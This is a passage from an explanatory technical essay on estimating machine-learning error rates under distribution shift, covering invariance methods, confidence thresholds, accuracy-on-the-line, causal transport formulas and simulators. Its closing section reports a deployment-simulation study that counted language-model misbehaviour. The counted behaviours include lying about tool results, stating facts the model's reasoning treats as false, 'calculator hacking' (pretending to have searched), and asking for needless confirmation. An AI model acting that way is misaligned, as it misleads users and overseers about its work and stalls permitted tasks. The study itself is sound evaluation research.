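The exact method ignores the second input and performs equally well in every environment. The practical method does worse than ordinary training in the new environment, because it checks only whether rescaling would help, and some predictors that aren't invariant pass that check. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. In this example, only the confidence of the predictions gets worse. All three predictors choose the class suggested by the first input, so each has an error rate of 10% everywhere. In another of their examples, which follows the original motivation for the method, ordinary training produces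 a predictor that is wrong 90% of the time in the new environment, while the practical method works as intended.

They also show that the exact method can select a suboptimal predictor. When several predictors are invariant, the method selects the one with the lowest risk in the training environments. But an invariant predictor's risk can change from one environment to another, so a different one may perform better in the new environment.

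Results on realistic data have been disappointing too. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared ordinary training with methods designed for unseen environments. These methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the researchers planted an extremely strong misleading clue, and even then they performed poorly compared with a model that ignored the clue. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms made their representations invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which no such method consistently beat ordinary training on the two main benchmark suites.

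Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, sensibly proposes judging an assumption by whether it is roughly true in real problems and whether some algorithm can benefit from it when it is. Invariance may well meet the first condition, but so far its benefits are clear mainly in artificial examples.

### Carrying a confidence threshold over

Some estimators rely on a numerical pattern that has held in past environments rather than on a stable relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, an evaluator could plot the error rate against the marker rate at the first clinic and the hospital, then extend the line to the second clinic. The line gives 12.5% if the hospital's true error rate is 10.25%, and 14% if it is 11%. These match the covariate-shift and label-shift answers, respectively, because the error rate rises linearly with the marker rate under either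 assumption. But with 1,000 patients at each site, the standard error of the forecast is about 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5-point difference between the two answers.

Other researchers have fitted similar lines to various measures of distance between distributions. Garg and colleagues object that the relation between distance and accuracy can differ greatly from one kind of shift to another, and they demonstrate a failure on a real-world shift. Their own estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence, needs no labelled environments besides P. It uses the model's confidence in three steps:

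1. Give each case a score, such as the probability that the model assigns to its chosen class.
2. Using labelled cases from P, find the threshold t at which the share of cases scoring below t equals the error rate: P(score < t) = R_P.
3. Estimate R_Q as the share of new inputs that score below the same threshold: Q(score < t).

Suppose an image classifier has an error rate of 8%, and 8% of the test images score below 0.7. If 15% of the images in deployment score below 0.7, the estimate of R_Q is 15%. The number of images below the threshold has to match the number that the model gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same images.

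A simpler estimator would average the chances of error implied by the model's confidence figures. That works if the figures are accurate under Q, but *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many methods for correcting them have difficulty keeping them accurate after a shift. Average Thresholded Confidence instead requires that the share of inputs below t still match the error rate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the correct threshold under Q could differ, but report that the old one worked remarkably well. On a range of image and language benchmarks, they found the method's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

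In the clinic example, the threshold doesn't carry over. The model has only two confidence levels, 80% for marker-positive patients and 95% for marker-negative ones. To match an error rate of 8%, the threshold has to count 40% of the marker-positive patients, chosen at random, as errors. At the second clinic, where 50% of patients are marker-positive, this gives an estimated error rate of 20%, but the actual rate is 12.5% under covariate shift and 14% under label shift. Averaging the model's stated chances of error gives exactly 12.5%. Two confidence levels are a harsh test for a method designed for continuous scores, but the example shows that the threshold rule is a separate assumption that doesn't follow from either covariate shift or label shift.

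The method's success on past benchmarks is evidence about similar shifts. However, its estimates were usually too optimistic in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, so an evaluator shouldn't treat them as safe upper limits on error.

Researchers still use the idea. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models to get a better score, then sets the threshold on labelled data from P in the same way. *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods of this kind. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* argues that thresholds set on old data can still work when inputs and outcomes shift together, but that only new labels or a further assumption can justify relying on them.

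For language models, a better score may come from the network's internal features. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) compared ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct after changes to the prompt such as typos, a different language or new phrasing. On one task, rephrasing lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%. Predictors based on the internal features that cause the answer held up better than those based on other features, and one such method did best on 8 of the 10 tests. These results are promising, but the predictors also rely on examples from the original distribution, so using them still requires assuming that the internal mechanism works the same way on new prompts.

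### Accuracy on the line

Another regularity concerns many models in the same two environments. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained models of many kinds on data from P and measured their accuracy under both P and Q. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line:

probit(accuracy under Q) ≈ a · probit(accuracy under P) + b.

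The probit function uses the bell curve to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

The experiments involved more than 3,000 models. Most of the shifts that they list as linear had an R² above 0.97, where 1 means a perfect linear fit. These included new versions of well-known image tests, and satellite photographs from later years. Old and new types of model fell on the same line. Changing the settings, the training time or the amount of data from P moved a model along the line but not off it. Accuracy was usually lower under Q, and although the loss is predictable, it can be large.

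Suppose two older diagnostic models had accuracies of 80% and 90% at the first clinic, and 70% and 82% at the second. A line through those points predicts that the clinic model, which is 92% accurate at the first clinic, will be about 85% accurate at the second, a 15% error rate. This assumes that the clinic model behaves like the older ones. Nothing has to stay the same between the clinics, but the line applies only to these two, and a third clinic would need its own.

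Fitting the line also requires labelled results from Q, and anyone who has the labelled cases can test the new model on them directly. The line is therefore most useful when a clinic publishes scores but can't share patient data, or when a team wants to choose between designs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate the line without labels. Where the accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other tend to fall on nearly the same line. Measuring those rates requires only unlabelled inputs, so an evaluator can use them to estimate a and b, but must then assume that the accuracies fall on a line.

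There were clear exceptions from the start. One dataset consists of tissue slides that doctors examine for breast cancer, and the shift is to a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that were 95% accurate at the old hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Models first trained on other data also followed a different line on wildlife photographs, though not on satellite images.

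### When to expect a line

In a simple theory from Miller and colleagues, each class of inputs forms a round, bell-shaped cloud in a high-dimensional space. The shift moves the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their spread, and pushes their centres in a random direction. A linear classifier chosen without information about that direction is very unlikely to point along it, so the push hardly affects its accuracy. All such classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ, where α is the factor by which the distance between the centres changes and γ is the factor by which the spread changes. The deviation from the line shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

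The theory also predicts that the linear relationship should fail if an adversary chooses the direction of the push to suit the models, if extra training data contains information about that direction, or if the clouds change shape instead of only growing or shrinking. The second case might explain the wildlife exception. Miller and colleagues tested the third by adding two kinds of noise to the same images. Noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave an R² of 0.93, while equal noise in every direction gave 0.44. This supports the theory, though real images are much more complicated than round clouds.

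LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, work with covariate shift and linear models that differ in how strongly training shrinks their weights towards zero. In their simplest case, both risks are a constant plus a multiple of the same number:

R_P = A · m + B and R_Q = C · m + D,

where m depends only on the amount of shrinkage. Removing m leaves a straight line between R_P and R_Q. More generally, they prove that a model with a lower error rate under P also has a lower one under Q, if the models belong to the same family and the problem has very many dimensions. Different families follow different curves. An evaluator should therefore be wary of using a line from older designs to judge a new one.

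A good fit can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) examines models trained on tables converted into text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. It finds that predictions of performance under shift can be spurious when the data isn't carefully curated. It also warns that accuracy may hide changes when some classes are rare.

### Cases where the line reverses

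Models that are more accurate under P can be less accurate under Q. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, are enough to cause this. A model has to use some feature to memorise a wrong label, and irrelevant features are convenient. If the wrong labels also appear in the test data from P, some of what the model memorises can improve its score there. But the model makes errors when the irrelevant features change.

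The more surprising reversals occur inside datasets where models with higher accuracy under P generally have higher accuracy under Q. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote a program that searches the cases from Q for a subset on which models with higher accuracy under P do worse. On chest X-rays from a hospital system that supplied no training data, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the X-rays. In other datasets, the reversed subsets they found contained about half of the online comments and a quarter of the wildlife photographs, but only 6% of the sketches.

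A program that searches for a reversal might find one by chance, so the subsets were checked on models that had played no part in the search. The reversal remained, though its strength differed when the new models had a different type of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most difficult cases had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets aren't simply collections of hard or mislabelled cases.

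MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. This finding ranks the models against each other, and a low-ranked model can still be fairly accurate. On the tissue slides, every model did better than guessing, even on the reversed subset.

The overall line can still give the right average for the mix of patients on which it was fitted, but it can fail badly if the mix moves towards the reversed subset. The search for such subsets needs labelled cases from Q, so it cannot find them before the first outcomes arrive. It also needs as many as 4,200 trained models for one dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets so that others can test new models on them.

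They also tried vision-language models, which had not been trained specifically on these datasets, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on almost all the subsets they report. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both groups of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

The benchmarks may also explain why ordinary training looks so hard to beat. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading clues, and prove that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the line, so they conclude that these datasets do not test whether a model relies on such clues. This weakens both the case against invariant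 risk minimization and the case for trusting the line. Better tests would use environments where something has disrupted the old clues, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

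## Assuming a causal structure

The hospital's records do not show why the marker rate is high at the second clinic. An evaluator can use a causal model to state an assumed reason and work out which parts of the distribution would stay the same if that reason were correct.

### Structural causal models and selection diagrams

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value. Every observed variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody records. The function and the distribution of its background factors together make up the variable's mechanism. If the disease produces the marker, the model for the clinic is

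ill ← f₁(U₁)

marker ← f₂(ill, U₂)

U₁ stands for whatever makes 20% of the patients ill. U₂ stands for whatever makes the marker negative in 20% of the ill patients and positive in 5% of the healthy ones.

A causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from illness to marker, but leaves out the functions. A dashed, double-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause. Omitting an arrow is a substantive claim that one variable is not an input to the other's function.

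Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, extended these diagrams to cover two settings at once. Their selection diagram adds selection nodes, and an arrow from one of them to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the settings. A missing arrow means that the mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. Researchers therefore need to justify each missing arrow, since an arrow only allows for a difference. If every variable has a selection arrow, nothing learned in one setting carries over to the other.

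### A transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim asked when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another. They write P(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when an experimenter sets x, and P(y|x) for the probability of y among people who happen to have x. A causal effect is transportable if every causal model that fits the selection diagram, the experimental results from the old population, and the observable distributions of both populations gives the same effect in the new population. The effect is then identified, and the diagram is the connecting assumption.

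In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y in each age group z. They want the average effect in New York, where people are older. Age affects both who seeks treatment and how they respond, and the only selection arrow points to age. With P for Los Angeles and Q for New York, the derivation has three steps:

1. Split the effect by age: Q(y|do(x)) = Σ Q(y|do(x), z) · Q(z|do(x)), summing over age groups z.
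2. Replace Q(y|do(x), z) with P(y|do(x), z). Once the experimenter sets the treatment, the selection node can affect the outcome only through age, and each term already fixes the age group.
3. Replace Q(z|do(x)) with Q(z), because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age.

The result is the transport formula

Q(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) · Q(z).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population statistics. If the treatment cures 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and younger people make up 70% of Los Angeles and 40% of New York, the cure rate is 51% in Los Angeles and 42% in New York.

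The correct formula can depend on the causal structure even when the numbers are the same. Suppose z is language proficiency, which doesn't affect treatment or outcome but is correlated with age, and nobody recorded age. The trial finds a 60% cure rate among fluent speakers and 30% among the rest, and 70% of Los Angeles and 40% of New York are fluent. If the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers learn the language at different ages, no reweighting is needed, and the cure rate in New York is 51%, the same as in Los Angeles. If the age distributions differ, 51% will generally be wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that these cases can't be distinguished using the recorded variables alone, because any distribution that fits the proficiency diagram also fits the age diagram.

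In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) gives both formulas and a third, for a biological marker that lies between the treatment and the disease. The weights in the third formula are Q(z|x), the frequency of each marker level among people in the new population who took the treatment. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". An average causal effect is transportable exactly when it can be rewritten with these rules so that the selection nodes appear only in terms without a "do", which can be estimated by observing the new population alone.

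### Threats and licensing assumptions

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on generalising from studies mostly lists "threats", or explanations of what could go wrong, and rarely gives "licensing assumptions" under which the transfer would be valid. They blame the incentives, since listing threats looks prudent but stating an assumption invites others to think of ways it could fail. Threats can also be explained in plain English, whereas a precise assumption needs a formal language for differences between populations.

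Documentation for predictive models often has the same imbalance. "Performance may vary in other patient populations" is a threat, and it is true of every model. "The second clinic differs from the first only in how common the disease is" is a licensing assumption. Readers can use it to calculate an error rate for the second clinic, and a doctor there can object to it.

### Causal stories for the second clinic

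A fixed model's risk involves no experiment, so R_Q is transportable if the diagram and the observable distributions determine it. The second clinic's 50% marker rate leads to different answers under different diagrams.

If the disease produces the marker and only prevalence differs, the selection arrow points only to the disease. The missing arrow to the marker means P(marker|ill) stays the same. This is label shift, and the error rate is 14%.

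The marker might instead record an exposure that causes the disease, such as contact with a chemical. If only exposure differs, the missing arrow to the disease means P(ill|exposed) stays the same, so the answer is 12.5%, as under covariate shift. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, express covariate shift through the same kind of model. They give the input and the outcome independent background factors, a condition that is easy to overlook when drawing a single arrow.

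If both mechanisms may differ, the risk is not identified under either story, and the range is still 0% to 100%.

### Partial transportability

Some selection diagrams bound the target risk without determining its exact value. Jalaldoust and colleagues call the task of finding such a bound partial transportability. The evaluator considers every set of causal models that reproduces the source data and fits the selection diagram, and takes the highest target risk among them as the upper bound.

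In the clinic example, the label-shift diagram allows any prevalence at the second clinic until its marker rate is known. The model misclassifies 20% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, so its error rate must lie between 5% and 20%. Knowing the marker rate fixes the error rate at 14%.

Now suppose that prevalence is the same at both clinics but the laboratory differs, so the only selection arrow points to the marker. Then 20% of patients are ill and 50% test positive. At best, every ill patient tests positive, and the model is wrong only about the 30% who are healthy but test positive. At worst, no ill patient tests positive, and the model is wrong about the 50% who test positive and the 20% who are ill. The error rate is between 30% and 70%, far above the other two answers.

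An unrecorded common cause has a less obvious effect. Suppose some unrecorded trait affects both who is exposed and who falls ill. The exposed patients at the second clinic could then be different kinds of people, which would change P(ill|exposed) even though the disease mechanism is the same. In the worst case, the population consists of three types:

- 76% never fall ill. At the first clinic, none of them were exposed.
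- 16% fall ill whether exposed or not. At the first clinic, all of them were exposed.
- 8% fall ill only if they are not exposed. At the first clinic, half of them were exposed.

These shares reproduce the first clinic's table exactly. If all the exposed patients at the second clinic come from the 76%, the model wrongly predicts disease for half the patients and misses the 24% who are ill, for an error rate of 74%. In the best case, the error rate is zero.

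| Causal story | What may differ | R_Q |
|---|---|---|
| The disease produces the marker | How common the disease is | 14% |
| The exposure causes the disease | How common the exposure is | 12.5% |
| The disease produces the marker | How the marker responds to illness | 30% to 70% |
| The exposure causes the disease, and an unrecorded trait affects both | Who is exposed | 0% to 74% |
| Either story | Both mechanisms | 0% to 100% |

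Jalaldoust and colleagues take the method of sorting people by how they would respond from Balke and Pearl. If the variables are discrete, the number of response types is finite, however complicated the hidden factors are. The evaluator can therefore search over the possible shares of each type, keeping them equal across settings wherever the diagram has no selection arrow. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the highest risk found this way is a tight upper bound, so no smaller upper bound would be valid without further assumptions.

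### A predictor that is neither causal nor the best on the source data

The second example shows why a stable mechanism can matter more than the direction of a causal arrow. The outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten binary causes are present, and a hidden factor reverses the result 20% of the time. A variable W is almost a copy of the hidden factor in two source settings but is unrelated to it in the target. A variable Z copies the outcome 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. The mechanisms for the ten causes and W differ between settings, while those for the outcome and Z stay the same.

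| Classifier uses | Error, first source | Error, second source | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The equations give target errors of 50%, 20% and 5%, so the published figures are slightly off, but their order is right. The first classifier does best on the two sources combined but no better than guessing in the target. The second uses only direct causes, and its error is stable but fairly high. The third uses an effect of the outcome and does best in the target, because the mechanism that produces Z hasn't changed.

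### Searching for the worst target

Counting response types soon becomes impractical. A binary variable with five binary causes has 2 to the power of 32 possible response functions, more than four billion. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent mechanisms by neural networks. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, takes source data, a selection diagram and a fixed classifier, and proceeds as follows:

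1. Drop the variables that have no influence on the classifier's inputs or the outcome.
2. Split the rest into groups, keeping variables with shared hidden causes together.
3. If some source has the same mechanisms as the target for a whole group, learn that group from the source's data and leave it fixed.
4. Model the remaining groups with networks that must fit the source data and must be identical across settings wherever the diagram says so.
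5. Adjust whatever freedom is left to make the classifier's target error as large as possible.

A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses this search to train a classifier. It generates data from the worst target found so far, retrains the classifier to lower its highest error over all the data generated up to then, and repeats until the search finds no target that is much worse.

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested both on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. Red goes with the higher digits 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram lets the colouring mechanism change in the target. The estimated worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for a method that minimises the highest error across the source groups, and 65% for invariant risk minimization. Causal Robust Optimization learned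 to ignore colour and reached about 25%, which matches a classifier trained on grey images. As they acknowledge, the comparison is uneven because only their method was given the information that the colour mechanism could change.

Neural-TR's search can also underestimate the worst-case error, so its result is not a safe upper bound for a release decision. The theorem guarantees the true maximum, but a search by gradual improvement can stop below it. On the example with ten causes, Neural-TR put the first classifier's worst-case error at 90% and the third's at about 5%, but the example's equations allow worse targets. If W is nearly always the opposite of the hidden factor and the ten causes are almost never present, the first classifier is wrong nearly every time and the third in nearly 10% of cases.

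### Do causal predictors transfer better in practice?

The usual argument for causal predictors is that using only an outcome's direct causes gives the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes in a model's inputs. This assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes and that the outcome's mechanism is stable. But few datasets include every cause, and most shifts are not worst cases.

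Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the argument on 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to choose two sets of inputs. The causal set contained only inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome and that the outcome could not plausibly affect. A wider, "arguably causal" set added the uncertain cases. In the diabetes task, four of the 25 inputs were classed as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were classed as only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people eat and what they weigh.

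In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to causal inputs, in both the original and the new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Adding inputs that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, improved accuracy in new domains. Specialised causal methods, including invariant risk minimization, performed about as well as ordinary models trained on the causal inputs.

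Some of the accuracy gap is unsurprising, because in two of the hospital tasks the causal set had only five of the 7,491 inputs. But having few inputs doesn't explain why the causal models' accuracy also didn't hold up better in new domains. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory and conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data like theirs.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt relied on those assumptions without testing them. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps and found that many inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had the least stable relation to the outcome. Many inputs labelled non-causal had an almost perfectly stable relation to it, which would explain why using them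 helped. They suggest that Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some inputs or that unrecorded variables affected both inputs and outcomes.

They also simulated a case in which the causal model predicts better. The outcome is a·x plus s·(b·r) plus noise, where x is the causal input, r stands for several inputs treated as non-causal, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the new domain. There, a model that learned to add b·r is off by 2(b·r), while a model that ignored r is off by b·r. The arithmetic is right, but r helps to generate the outcome in this equation, so a structural causal model would count it as a cause. The simulation shows that unstable inputs do harm, which nobody disputes, but not that non-causal inputs are the unstable ones.

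The reply is probably right about why the causal models failed. But the failure still matters to an evaluator, because Nastl and Hardt's procedure is close to what a careful team would do before release: consult experts, choose the inputs that look causal, and hope that their relation to the outcome holds. It didn't work on any of the 16 tasks. Liu and colleagues also found that P(y|x) often changes in tabular data, perhaps because of missing variables. Building a model on causal inputs therefore doesn't justify omitting the selection arrow to the outcome.

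Simulated data suggest that the results don't depend on most of the inputs being causes. *When Shift Happens* (2025), which attributes shifts to hidden common causes, varied the ratio of causes to effects among 50 inputs. Ordinary methods performed well across the range, although no single method was always best.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why ordinary training so often beats invariant predictors. The available sources usually don't reveal which inputs are invariant, and even when they do, those inputs may predict the outcome only weakly in the deployment setting. They propose using causal knowledge to build several candidate models, then choosing among them with a few labelled cases from Q. For linear regression, they prove that this works when the candidates' risks under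 Q are far enough apart. The number of labelled cases needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in risk between the best candidate and its nearest rival. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably find the better candidate, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so partial causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different.

### Where the diagram comes from

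The main objection to this approach is that the diagram cannot be learned from P alone. For example, a model in which 20% of people are ill, and the marker is positive in 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy, produces the same clinic table as one in which 20% are exposed, and 80% of the exposed and 5% of the others fall ill. Park and Lee (2026) note in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that with more variables, the data can rule out some diagrams but usually leave more than one. Even a correct diagram of the first clinic doesn't show where the selection arrows belong, because they also concern the second clinic.

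Diagrams have testable consequences. For example, if the exposure causes the disease and only the disease mechanism differs between the clinics, the share of exposed patients should be 20% at both. The observed share at the second clinic is 50%, which refutes this diagram without any diagnoses from that clinic. But all five rows of the earlier table pass the same test, so choosing among them requires background knowledge.

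Pearl and Bareinboim accept that placing the selection arrows takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram for one population, and that their method assumes the analyst has that knowledge. They defend the method by arguing that any serious causal analysis of observational data requires similar judgements, and that a diagram lets others see and challenge them.

The defence is persuasive for a case like the clinic's, because people can often answer questions about mechanisms. Few doctors could say whether P(x|y) is the same at two sites, but they could easily find out whether both laboratories use the same test and threshold, or whether a new referral rule sends marker-positive patients to the second clinic. Each answer adds or removes an arrow in the causal diagram. If doubts remain, the evaluator can calculate the risk under every diagram the experts consider possible and report the range.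 If the experts can't exclude a different threshold, that range reaches 70%.

Park and Lee study how to choose actions, such as medical treatments, under this kind of uncertainty. One of their methods considers all the diagrams that can't be distinguished using the observational data and keeps every set of interventions that could be the best under at least one of them. Another uses partial transportability to bound how well each action would do in a new environment, then discards actions that can't be the best. The second method's guarantee holds only if the bounds are valid, so it still depends on the selection arrows.

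### Text and images

Clinical records have named variables that can serve as the nodes of a causal diagram, but photographs and prompts don't. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that text and images are hard to reason about in a causal framework, and that their approach suits a narrow class of problems in which someone can define the graph. The approach worked on the coloured digits because the researchers had built the images themselves and knew that colour, digit and label were the relevant variables. Nobody has agreed on the variables for the requests that users send to a language model, let alone on the arrows between those variables.

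One possible approach is to look for mechanisms that can be reused in a new arrangement. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which each case has three digits. In the source data, the label is the first digit minus the second, with some noise. In the target, it is the third minus the second. No subset of the digits has the same relation to the label in both settings, so a search for invariant inputs would find nothing. But the subtraction is the same, and someone who knows which digits it uses in each setting can learn it from the source and apply it to the target without new labels.

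When the causal diagram is unknown, the method tries many combinations of mechanisms learned from the source and uses labelled target cases to choose among them. It needs few labelled cases if a short combination fits, and more as the combinations get longer. The theory assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of values has a positive probability in both the source and the target. Short sequences of digits can meet the second condition, but ordinary language does not, because nobody would write most of the possible strings of words.

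## Using a simulator in place of deployment

An evaluator can run a model on artificial or recorded cases that resemble deployment and measure its risk on them. For example, an evaluator can replay users' past requests to a new language model and count the bad answers, without needing a causal diagram of those requests. The connecting assumption is that the simulator is faithful to Q, or at least that its errors have a known size.

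### The fidelity gap

Write S for the distribution of cases in the simulator and R_S for the model's risk there. Then

R_Q = R_S + (R_Q − R_S).

The bracketed term is the fidelity gap, the difference between the risk measured in the simulator and the risk in real use. It splits in the same way as the difference between R_Q and R_P. With L_S(x) and L_Q(x) for the model's expected loss in situation x in the simulator and in real use,

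R_Q − R_S = Σ [Q(x) − S(x)] · L_S(x) + Σ Q(x) · [L_Q(x) − L_S(x)].

The first sum is the effect of wrong cases, which are situations that come up too often or too rarely in the simulator. The second is the effect of wrong responses, where the situation is right but what follows in the simulator differs from what would follow in the world.

Suppose the evaluator builds a simulator of the second clinic in which 40% of patients are marker-positive and a marker result means what it meant at the first clinic. The simulated error rate is 0.4 · 20% + 0.6 · 5% = 11%. If label shift holds, the true rate is 14%, which is 3 points higher. Half of this gap comes from wrong cases, because 50% of the real clinic's patients are marker-positive (0.1 · 20% − 0.1 · 5% = 1.5 points). The other half comes from wrong responses. The real error rate is 4% instead of 20% among marker-positive patients and 24% instead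 of 5% among marker-negative ones, which adds 0.5 · (−16%) + 0.5 · 19% = 1.5 points. The errors in the two groups' responses contribute −8 and +9.5 points, which nearly cancel, so a small overall gap doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

Simulating a million patients would reduce the sampling error in the 11% estimate to a few hundredths of a percentage point but leave both parts of the gap unchanged. The evaluator can correct the wrong cases by simulating the marker rate observed at the second clinic, which raises the estimate to 12.5%, but correcting the wrong responses requires diagnoses.

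An evaluator who can't measure the gap may still be able to bound it. If the real error rate is known to be within a factor of 1.5 of the simulated one, R_Q lies between 11%/1.5 = 7.3% and 11% · 1.5 = 16.5%. That range includes both the covariate-shift and label-shift answers. The factor of 1.5 plays the same role as the radius of a bounded shift and, like the radius, needs to be justified.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

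The most detailed public test of a simulator for language models comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues call their method Deployment Simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, called the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
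3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real traffic and compare.

If each flagged reply has a loss of 1 and every other reply a loss of 0, the risk is the rate of flagged replies. The grader was also a language model, and any mistakes it made affect both the forecast and the outcome.

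The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Q is therefore a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic.

Each simulation covers one reply. In real use, the new model would also have written the earlier replies, and the user might have responded differently. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

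### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods can forecast nine kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, across three changes of model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

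Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the test prompts. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7, which is a less impressive lead. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than a coin toss.

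Forecasting the actual rates is harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, covering the disallowed content and other problems such as lying about tools. They filed the first forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulator and filed new ones in April. By then users already had the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

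| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
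| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This behavior was forecast to almost disappear, but it tripled.

The main preregistered test compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The score measured how surprising the real counts would be if a forecast were correct. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but worse on average, so the test failed (p = 0.66). The researchers found and corrected a transcription error that had favoured their method, but the test had also failed before the correction (p = 0.20). A second test, against rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the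 outcomes.

Their defence is that many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the old rate for eight. But an evaluator can't know before release which behaviours those will be, and can only pick out the ones for which the simulation forecasts a large change. By the published figures, GPT-5.4 had eight of these. Five moved in the forecast direction, and the forecast was closer than the old rate for only four of the eight.

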